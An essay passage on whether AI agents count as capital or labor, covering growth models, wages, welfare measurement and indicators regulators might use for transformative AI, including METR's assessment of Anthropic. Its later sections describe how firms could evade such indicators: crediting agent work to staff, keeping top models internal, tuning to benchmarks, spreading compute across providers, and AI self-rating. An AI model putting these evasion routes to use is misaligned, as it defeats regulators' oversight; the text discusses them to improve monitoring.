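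An elasticity of 3 may be too high for such a short period. Korinek and colleagues chose half of a long-run estimate because investors worldwide finance compute and companies can build it in a year or two. But they acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower figure. The substantial scenario needs 13.8 percent more capital than the no-AI path, or about $14.5 trillion for an economy with America's $105 trillion of capital. If AI investment rises as the industry told the BIS it expects, companies worldwide will spend roughly $6 trillion to $8 trillion on AI from 2026 to 2029, before depreciation. Unless other investment supplied the rest, capital would become more expensive than in the scenario, or firms would use less AI.

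The model also has only one kind of capital, so it doesn't separate compute from other equipment. In the model, when demand for chips goes up, an electrician's van gets more expensive too. That could happen in practice if data centers absorbed savings that would have paid for vans. But if chips were scarce while everything else kept its old price, chip owners might take the whole gain from AI, but the average wage at full employment would not fall below the no-AI path, because firms could still produce in the old way at the old cost. Estimates of lost wages therefore depend on whether the AI buildout makes ordinary capital more expensive, and we can't learn that from a model with one kind of capital.

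### Jobs and pay in the three scenarios

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
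| Wage in other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, outcomes differ widely by occupation, which the average wage doesn't show. Pay for electricians and nursing aides rises by a third because AI makes everything else more abundant, while office workers earn less than they would have without AI. The gains are probably too large, because in the model a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay.

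In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls by a quarter but GDP is a third larger, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60). Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, uses this result to argue that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. That is right, though here higher pay for people with jobs only just makes up for the lost pay of people without them, while capital income rises 81 percent.

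The number of jobs lost to AI also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive pay closes half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. In their extreme scenario, if cognitive pay adjusted immediately, it would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If closing half the gap took about seven years, cognitive pay would be 2.8 percent above that path, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Both cases assume the same AI, so a forecast of job losses means little without the accompanying forecast of pay.

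### When the price of computing sets the wage

Restrepo looks much further ahead, to a world where compute can do all valuable work and keeps getting more abundant. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. In his model, the economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that growth can't do without, such as producing energy or food. If all work is of this kind, output is

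Y = A × (Q + human work measured in compute)

where Q is the amount of compute and A is what one unit of it adds to output. This is the effective-labor sum again, with the worker converted into chips instead of the chips into workers.

A worker's wage is then the amount of compute needed to do the same work, times A, the output added by each unit of compute. Suppose a chip adds $10,000 a year to output and AI needs three chips to match a bookkeeper. The bookkeeper earns $30,000 a year. No firm would pay more, because it could rent three chips instead. If bookkeepers earned only $25,000, firms would hire them to free up chips for other work, until the wage rose to $30,000.

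For an economy of 100 million people whose work would take five chips each, on average, the same calculation gives:

| Chips | Output | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $10 trillion | $50,000 | 50% |
| 5 billion | $55 trillion | $50,000 | 9% |
| 50 billion | $505 trillion | $50,000 | 1% |

People earn $5 trillion in every row. Their share falls toward zero because everything else grows.

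Better algorithms don't necessarily push wages down further. If AI came to need half as many chips for every kind of work, a bookkeeper would be worth 1.5 chips instead of three, but each chip would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be $30,000. Bookkeepers' wages would fall further only if AI's efficiency improved more at bookkeeping than at other work.

People might keep doing some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance. Restrepo finds that these workers still wouldn't share in growth, because firms would automate their jobs if their pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them.

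He also shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their work must be worth at least as much in the wider economy. The argument assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land or machines, its workers would have to outbid AI companies for them. That is why wages can fall in Korinek and colleagues' model, where AI makes equipment more expensive for everyone.

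Individual workers can still lose a lot during the transition. If compute is the scarce input, firms automate each kind of work gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the necessary algorithms don't exist yet, pay can drop suddenly once they are developed. For example, a surgeon might earn $400,000 while no AI can operate, and $200,000 once a system that needs 20 chips can do the whole job.

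### A labor share that includes machines

The labor share falls in both models because AI's income goes to capital or compute. If statisticians counted that income as labor income instead, the fall could disappear from the official figures. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the equations imply that capital doing automated tasks earns about 12 percent of national income:

| Share of income | Without AI | Extreme scenario, AI pay in capital income | Extreme scenario, AI pay in labor income |
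|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| Capital | 40% | 55% | 43% |

The last column looks like a small change in an ordinary economy, although people's share has dropped by 15 percentage points. In the chip example, the labor share would stay at 100 percent however many chips there were, even if the human part of it shrank to 1 percent. An economist who adds AI to labor in a production function therefore still needs to measure human pay separately.

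The current practice of leaving AI out of labor income avoids this problem, but comparisons between industries can mislead. Suppose an accounting firm takes in $100 and pays $60 in wages, then replaces $20 of wages with $10 worth of AI. If it owns the AI, its labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent. If it rents the AI, the $10 is a purchased service, which reduces the firm's value added to $90. Its labor share then falls only to 44 percent, and the rest of the fall appears in the AI company's figures.

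The labor share normally compares wages with GDP, which doesn't subtract depreciation, such as wear on chips. If AI earns $10 and $6 of that replaces worn-out chips, its owners can spend only $4. The labor share of GDP would then exaggerate how much owners had gained, so statisticians should also report the share after depreciation. Korinek and colleagues apply a 5 percent depreciation rate to all capital, which is far too low for chips.

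### What has happened to jobs so far

In an analysis done mostly in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effects on the labor market as a whole were so far small and somewhat mixed. They see some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is probably still to come.

Programming is the clearest case. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that the number of coders kept rising after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but much more slowly, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ them doesn't explain the change. Coders make up about 3.7 percent of American workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Even if a tenth of them lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points.

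*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing or leaving jobs any faster. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026), from the Dallas Fed, concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

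Korinek and colleagues' model would produce slower hiring without more layoffs at this stage. About 7 percent of cognitive workers in the model leave their jobs for unemployment in a normal year. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by only 3.9 percent over three and a half years, so firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave.

Payroll records also suggest that jobs adjust before pay does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The drop was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping with it, and pay changed much less than employment. (These results are from the paper's November 2025 version, which was revised in August 2026.) If pay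 keeps adjusting this slowly, more of AI's harm to workers will be unemployment than Korinek and colleagues assume.

AI may not be the main cause, though. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The timing fits rising interest rates better than AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed. This suggests the damage is still limited, but it doesn't contradict Kaymak's result, since many graduates work in occupations that AI hardly affects.

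None of this evidence favors one scenario over another yet. Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

### Data that would tell the models apart

Fewer jobs for young programmers would fit a model that counts AI as capital and one that counts it as labor, as long as AI replaces programmers in both. Pay is more informative, particularly in jobs that AI can't do:

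| | AI mostly helps workers | AI takes over part of the work | AI can do all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in exposed jobs | Rises | Falls behind other pay | Follows the cost of computing |
| Pay in other jobs | Rises | Rises fastest, if capital is plentiful | No such jobs remain |
| Human share of income | Roughly steady | Falls if automation is fast enough | Falls toward zero |

A rise in electricians' pay relative to office workers' would be early evidence for the middle column, unless a construction boom explained it. Building data centers takes a lot of electricians, so economists would also have to look at the pay of nursing aides and cooks.

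Statisticians could also track the rental prices of chips and ordinary equipment separately. If the stock of chips grew 30 percent while their rental price rose 10 percent, the supply elasticity would be about 3, and if the price rose 30 percent it would be about 1. This calculation works only when higher demand drives the growth. If chips are simply getting cheaper to make, the stock can grow while the rent falls, and the two figures are a poor guide to the elasticity. Rents for vans and offices would show whether AI is making other workers' equipment more expensive.

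To test Restrepo's prediction, economists would need to compare what people and agents cost for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 costs roughly a tenth as much as an engineer, or less, for debugging. If agents could do the whole job, engineers' pay would have to fall toward the agents' price, or the engineers would move to work where they save more compute. Ordinary wage data can't distinguish these outcomes from a third, in which engineers keep their pay because they have stopped debugging and spend the day on things agents can't do. Economists would need payroll records linked to what people do at work, including in their next job if they lose this one.

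## How the choice changes measures of human welfare

Someone who loses a job to AI may still benefit from cheaper goods, a free chatbot, or a pension fund that owns AI companies. Economists usually use GDP per person to judge whether people are better off overall. The United Nations' draft *Introduction* to the 2025 accounting rules warns that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being". AI could widen the gap between GDP and well-being, and counting AI agents as labor can make that gap harder to see.

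### Output per person and per worker

Suppose an economy roughly the size of America's has 340 million people, 165 million workers and a GDP of $30 trillion. In one future, AI adds as much work as all the human workers do, and GDP rises 52 percent, as in the earlier example with fixed capital. In another, AI only takes over the work of 33 million people, who lose their jobs, and GDP stays the same.

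| GDP divided by | Before AI | AI doubles the work done | AI replaces a fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $88,000 | $134,000 | $88,000 |
| Human workers | $182,000 | $276,000 | $227,000 |
| Human and AI workers | $182,000 | $138,000 | $182,000 |

In the first future, people are 52 percent richer on average, yet output per human and AI worker falls 24 percent. In the second, output per human worker rises 25 percent although there is no more to go around and a fifth of workers have lost their pay. For living standards, the right number to divide by is the whole population, because people live on the output whether or not they work. (An economist who thought AIs were consumers too would have to add them to the population.)

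Because statisticians measure labor in hours worked, official productivity would rise in the second future, and a government could mistake mass layoffs for prosperity.

### What is left after replacing the chips

GDP doesn't subtract depreciation, so it can overstate what people gain from AI. If GDP rises from 100 to 110 because of an AI stock worth 25 that loses a quarter of its value every year, replacing the lost value takes 6.25 of the extra output. People can consume or save only 3.75 more than before. If the AI stock lost 40 percent of its value a year, replacing the loss would take the whole gain.

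Net domestic product is GDP minus this depreciation and, under the 2025 rules, minus the depletion of natural resources. The table leaves out depletion and assumes that ordinary capital loses 12 a year, close to the proportion in the sample accounts in the United Nations' *Communicating and Disseminating Macroeconomic Statistics*.

| | Before AI | With AI as capital | With AI as labor |
|---|---|---|---|
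| GDP | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Depreciation of ordinary capital | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Depreciation of AI | none | 6.25 | none |
| Net product | 88 | 91.75 | 98 |
| Rise in net product | | 4.3% | 11.4% |

The last two columns describe the same economy. Calling AI labor removes the deduction because national accountants don't subtract anything when workers age or their skills go out of date. They also don't subtract workers' food and rent, which count as consumption. Replacing a chip doesn't in itself make anyone better off, so the capital label is better for measuring welfare. Accountants who preferred the labor label could still treat replacement chips as a running cost, like electricity, but then GDP would rise only to 103.75.

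Economists wanted more attention to net product long before AI agents existed. A 2009 report by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, cited in a United Nations guidance note, recommended this as a first step toward a better measure of living standards. Statisticians had neglected net product mainly because depreciation is hard to estimate. The draft rules now call net measures "conceptually superior" because they better reflect what production costs. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) makes growth in net product the preferred measure of economic growth, though only alongside GDP growth.

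GDP will probably still be the headline measure for some years. *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* (Harper, 2025) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt the new rules. India already publishes net product, but according to KNN India it has never been the country's main growth figure, even though depreciation takes about 11 percent off Indian GDP.

The deduction for depreciation is unusually large for AI. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, an analysis by the investment firm Research Affiliates, projects $650 billion of AI capital spending in 2026. If chips earn most of their return in their first three years, only about $215 billion of that will add to the capital stock, and the rest will offset the lost value of older equipment.

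But net product won't necessarily subtract all of that lost value. Under the rules, a loss from falling prices goes into a separate revaluation account. Suppose the AI stock worth 25 loses 10 percent of its value to wear and another 15 percent because equally good chips have become cheaper. Net product then subtracts 2.5 instead of 6.25. That is defensible, because keeping the same computing capacity costs about 2.5, but the owners have also lost the other 3.75. Growth in net product will therefore depend a good deal on how statisticians divide these losses between wear and falling prices.

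### Who owns the AI

Wages go directly to the people who do the work. Capital income reaches people only if they own a business or shares, have a pension fund that owns them, or receive government benefits or services funded by taxes on that income. Two economies with the same GDP can therefore have very different typical household incomes.

Take 100 households that each earn $60,000 in wages, in an economy where capital earns another $4 million. AI then raises capital income to $6 million and leaves wages unchanged. Average income rises from $100,000 to $120,000 in every row of this table, but the median depends on ownership:

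| Who owns the capital | Median income before AI | Median income with AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten households own all of it | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0% |
| Ten households own it, and a 25% tax on its income is shared equally | $70,000 | $75,000 | 7% |
| Ten households own half, and everyone's pensions share the rest equally | $80,000 | $90,000 | 13% |
| Everyone owns an equal part | $100,000 | $120,000 | 20% |

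As with the labor share, counting AI's $2 million as labor income would hide this, because labor income per household would appear to rise from $60,000 to $80,000 although nobody's pay had changed.

The 2025 rules call for countries to publish household income and wealth for each tenth of the population, along with the median and, if possible, the top 5 and 1 percent, which should make the differences between these rows easier to see. IPSP (2026) points out that household income and consumption correspond closely to households' economic welfare, yet economists and the media give them little attention compared with GDP per person. In the example, if ten households own everything, the top half of households has 2.3 times the income of the bottom half before AI and 3 times with it. If ownership is equal, the two halves have the same income both before AI and with it.

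Income figures alone can still miss gains from AI. If an AI company keeps its profits instead of paying dividends, its share price may rise, but national accountants treat the increase as a holding gain rather than income. That gain appears in households' net worth. Another United Nations guidance note recommends net worth and disposable income over GDP as measures of people's economic well-being. A worker whose pension fund owns the shares may wait decades for the money. Profits that go to shareholders abroad add to a country's GDP but not to its national income.

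### Free services and work at home

Even a perfect record of everyone's income would leave out benefits that nobody pays for. Coyle and Poquiz (October 2025) report that about 15.5 million people subscribed to ChatGPT's standard paid service in May 2025, or about 4 percent of an estimated 400 million weekly users. The other users got something of value, but household consumption in the national accounts does not include it.

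Economists have proposed valuing free services at what they cost to provide, at the price of the paid version, or at what users say they are worth. These methods can give very different values. Suppose a free user costs the company $3 a month, a subscription costs $20 a month, and the user would accept $11 a month to give up the service. The subscription price probably overstates what the service is worth to most free users, since they have chosen not to pay it.

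GDP can even fall as people become better off. If a family stops paying $300 for tax advice because a free chatbot gives equally good answers, GDP falls by $300 until the family spends the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz expect similar effects when AI replaces a visit to a doctor or speeds up legal work. They cite Hulten and Nakamura's term for this, "output-saving technical change", and call the result a "paradox of efficiency". They expect this paradox mostly in the short run, because people and companies will eventually find other uses for the money and labor they save.

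National accountants also leave out the cooking, cleaning and child care that members of a household do for each other. The United Nations draft defends this on practical grounds. Including this work would add large estimated values that make it harder to see what is happening in markets. Anyone who cooked dinner at home would also count as self-employed, so almost no one would count as unemployed. A household robot therefore adds to GDP when a family buys it, but the cleaning it does afterward adds nothing.

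The choice between labor and capital directly affects the separate accounts of housework that some countries publish. These accounts usually value housework at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. Suppose a couple spends ten hours a week on chores, valued at $20 an hour, and a robot cuts this to four hours, giving them six more free hours and leaving the home just as clean. If the account counts only human labor, the value of housework falls from $200 to $80 a week. If it also counts the robot's services as the return on household capital, the total could stay at $200. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want statisticians to develop measures of household capital and productivity.

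Improvements in quality are also easy to miss, particularly in public services, which statisticians often value at cost. If AI helps a hospital cure the same number of patients for $8 million instead of $10 million, its measured output falls by a fifth. If the hospital still spends $10 million but cures more patients, its measured output doesn't change.

### Measuring time and outcomes

Coyle and Poquiz propose measuring the time that AI saves and the results that services achieve, such as accurate diagnoses, instead of relying only on spending. They cite the economist Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet did, because it changed how people, especially women, spent their days. Existing surveys of how people use their time are infrequent, lack detail and have little connection to production statistics. Coyle and Poquiz suggest supplementing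 them with anonymized records from apps, phones and household devices, but technology companies would have to share those records.

This would be valuable, especially if statisticians started before agents became common in homes, so that they had a baseline for later figures. But saved time isn't always a benefit that GDP has missed. When an agent saves an employee an hour, the employer may use the hour to produce more, which GDP already includes, or may cut the employee's hours and pay. Time saved on chores is a clearer addition to welfare. Outcomes are also hard to attribute to AI, since patients may recover faster because of a new drug. There is also no agreed way to combine faster recoveries and free time in a single measure.

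### What people would want for giving up AI

Surveys can measure the benefits of AI in dollars. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. The researchers asked Americans who use generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person saw only one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted at each amount.

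| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average compensation wanted per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation wanted per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives a 2025 median of $2.27. The total is the average times the number of users times 12. It is much larger than the roughly $14 billion that AI companies were expected to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025, but only about 0.6 percent of US GDP.

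The same group of researchers produced the other recent estimates. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure of $97 billion for 2024. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, updates the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The total rose between March and July because the number of users grew, even though the average user's valuation fell slightly.

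These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about the price of lunch, and if everyone valued it at that median, the total for March 2026 would be only $16 billion.

The total also depends on the highest offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap valuations at $500 a month, which they call conservative because some people would want more. But their fitted curve falls so slowly at high amounts that the cap largely determines the average. If the curve is reconstructed from the published average and median, a cap of $200 would cut the total from $172 billion to about $90 billion, and a cap of $1,000 would raise it to about $280 billion. With no cap, the average would be infinite. The curve may also exaggerate the highest valuations, because it implies that about 18 percent of users would refuse $500, while the paper reports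 that 12 percent did. The median depends much less on these choices.

The way the question is asked also affects the answers. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because their income limits what they can pay. Nobody in these surveys had to go without AI. Collis has described experiments in which the choices have real consequences, which reduces the risk of careless answers. Without such experiments, the surveys are more reliable for tracking changes than for estimating AI's total value, because any exaggeration is probably similar each time.

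Researchers could check the survey figures against time-use data. At $20 an hour, the average of $124.50 is equivalent to about six hours a month, and the median to about half an hour. If frequent users save far less time than that, either they get something else from AI, such as better answers or company, or the survey figures are too high.

Even accurate answers can't simply be added to GDP. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and some of what it helps them produce is already in GDP. Each person also imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A job applicant might want $100 to write cover letters without AI while rivals use it, but lose nothing if no applicant could use it. Adding up such answers exaggerates what AI is worth to applicants as a group.

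The surveys also leave out workers' losses from AI. About a fifth of respondents thought new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. If someone who values AI at $124.50 a month loses a job that paid $4,000 a month, the estimate of consumer surplus still includes the $124.50 but doesn't subtract the lost pay.

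## How the choice changes the indicators used to govern advanced AI

Governments also want warning of large changes from AI before those changes affect people's jobs and incomes. Researchers call AI that would bring such changes "transformative AI", but disagree on what would count. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, quoted in *The Economics of p(doom)*, required a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper's own definition requires machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. A regulator could test what machines can do before the economy had changed much, but nobody could confirm a new industrial revolution until it was well under way.

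According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that increases total factor productivity (TFP) growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". This lower limit is vague, and the average depends on the country and the period. If TFP normally grows 1 percent a year, the threshold is between 3 and 5 percent. In a 2024 draft, the same researchers set no TFP threshold. They instead listed 19 indicators and warned that none would necessarily mark a sharp boundary.

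### Why a TFP threshold could miss an explosion

One reason Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for why TFP might grow so fast is that AI could make cognitive labor much more abundant relative to other inputs. But if growth accountants measured AI's cognitive work as an input, they would subtract its contribution to output growth when calculating TFP growth.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can reach 30 percent a year without better technology. To illustrate that extreme case, suppose output, ordinary machines and AI workers all grow 30 percent a year, and human hours grow 0.5 percent.

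| What statisticians do | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|
| Leave out AI workers, and give capital today's weight of 40% | 17.7% |
| Leave out AI workers, and give capital a weight of 90% | 3.0% |
| Measure AI workers as an input | 0% |

The economy could move from the first row to the second without any change in method. As AI's owners collect more of the national income, statisticians who don't measure AI would count that income as a return on capital, which would give more weight to the growth of ordinary machines. Output doubles in under three years in every row, but depending on the row, the economy passes the threshold easily, barely or not at all.

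Measured TFP growth would include part of a real boom, because if AI companies learned to get more AI out of the same chips and staff, TFP in their industry would rise. But better statistics would tend to lower measured TFP growth. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that when AI capital goes uncounted, statisticians may wrongly credit its contribution to TFP. Correcting this could move an economy back below the threshold, as in the earlier example where measuring AI cut TFP growth from 4.5 to 0.7 percent.

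Output per human hour is a safer figure to watch because it grows about 29 percent a year in all three rows. A RAND paper splits this growth into better labor, more capital per hour and TFP. A government that published all three parts would see the boom whichever part statisticians had recorded it in, but it still wouldn't know the cause. For example, US productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, according to the Washington think tank EIG (2026), but the rise began when AI investment was still small.

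### Chips, agents or trade

Regulators who don't want to wait for productivity figures can use earlier indicators, and which ones they choose depends on whether they count AI agents as capital or as labor.

| AI as | Indicators | Early sign of | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Chips, power use, investment | Capacity, before anyone uses it | Better algorithms, idle chips |
| Labor | Share of work done by agents, human-equivalent workers | Delegation inside firms, before jobs or output change | Whether the work was worth doing |
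| A separate economy | AI output, what AI buys from people and sells to them | AI production outgrowing what people pay for it | AI that companies keep for themselves |

Chips and power plants are hard to hide and slow to build. But *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment and data-center electricity only as preconditions for a deeper change, which seems right. A fixed limit on computing also becomes less strict over time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, a limit set this year will allow models next year that would take three times that much computing today. A company could also stay under a limit by spreading its work across several cloud providers, joint ventures or countries.

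OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how easily computing shifts between models even when nobody is trying to evade a rule. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the computing this freed. Those figures imply that total computing in these workloads fell by only about 2 percent. A regulator who tracked only total chip use would hardly have noticed the restriction.

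Measures of agents' work would show such a change sooner if they separated the models, but they are hard to interpret because the amount of work isn't fixed. Korinek and his co-authors noted in 2024 that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AIs a relatively useless measure, because having AIs changes what work a company does. In a May survey, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked about speed and value separately because people can look much faster when they use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

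A company could manipulate the share of work attributed to its agents. Suppose its staff do 1,000 hours of work a week and its agents do what would take people another 250, so agents do 20 percent of the work. If the agents also run checks that would have taken people 750 hours, and that nobody would have paid people to do, their share rises to 50 percent. A company that wanted to stay below a limit on that share could instead credit every job to the employee who approved it.

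Treating AI as a separate economy suggests an indicator that the other two views don't, the amount of human labor AI needs to buy. Based on Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, AI bought about 7 cents' worth of human labor for every dollar of services it sold. That figure should fall if AI began to improve and run itself, but it would also fall if AI companies simply sold more, so a fall alone wouldn't show that AI was becoming self-sufficient. AI output is easier to distort, because the adjustment for quality relies on benchmarks, and companies can tune their models to them. A company that wanted to look small could also keep its best model off the market and use it only for its own research.

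### Testing the indicators on AI research

Research inside AI companies is the hardest test for these indicators because agents could speed it up greatly before anyone outside bought anything. In a July paper, METR (2026) distinguished evidence about what AI contributes to research from evidence about how fast models are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September one, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. It counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, although a company can produce more of both without getting a better model.

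The table uses a stricter division. Most of the figures appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent use by OpenAI's median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 a day (August) | $2,400 a day (October) | Input |
| Agent running time at OpenAI, in eight-hour days | 3.1 per human workday (August) | 5.7 per researcher per day (October) | Input |
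| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Input |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Result of single tasks |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks that they finish unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | Result of single tasks |
| Speed of improvement on Anthropic's capability index | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 (since October 2025) | Result for the company |

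The input measures vary widely with the unit used. Measured by running time, agents run for 5.7 days for each day a researcher works, which makes OpenAI's research workforce 6.7 times as large. Measured by cost, $2,400 of agent use per researcher per day makes it only 1.6 times as large, if we guess that a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day. OpenAI's staff seem to value agents at closer to the lower figure. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If the smaller team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive.

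Anthropic's 26 percent figure belongs with the labor indicators because Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The ratings come partly from Claude itself, which is an obvious weakness if a regulator relies on the figure.

OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring results, but they depend on which tasks people hand over. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The same agents would have an overall success rate of 38.5 percent if a quarter of their tasks were checks and the rest were inference coding, and 65.5 percent if three-quarters were checks. OpenAI's task mix changed between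 March and October, so some of the rise from 23 to 46 percent may come from people learning what to delegate.

Benchmarks can mislead in the other direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

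### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure results for a whole company. METR's team spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The figure of 1.9 compares rates of increase on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect it. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4.

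METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks.

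METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier acceleration. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

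Without results like these, a regulator would have to convert faster work into faster progress, and there is no agreed rate for doing so. Anthropic estimated that to double overall progress, AI would need to boost its employees' productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40 times, and argues that about 5 times would be enough. If research speed is proportional to labor raised to some power, with computing held fixed, the exponent is about 0.19 if doubling the speed takes 40 times the labor, and 0.43 if it takes 5 times. This is the same dispute over bottlenecks that arises in the growth forecasts, and classifying agents as capital or labor does not settle it.

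### Observed and expected acceleration

A company's choice of words can matter when a measurement is close to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's published August report put its researchers' speed-up from AI at less than double. An unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

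On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its safety policy, either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold. Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

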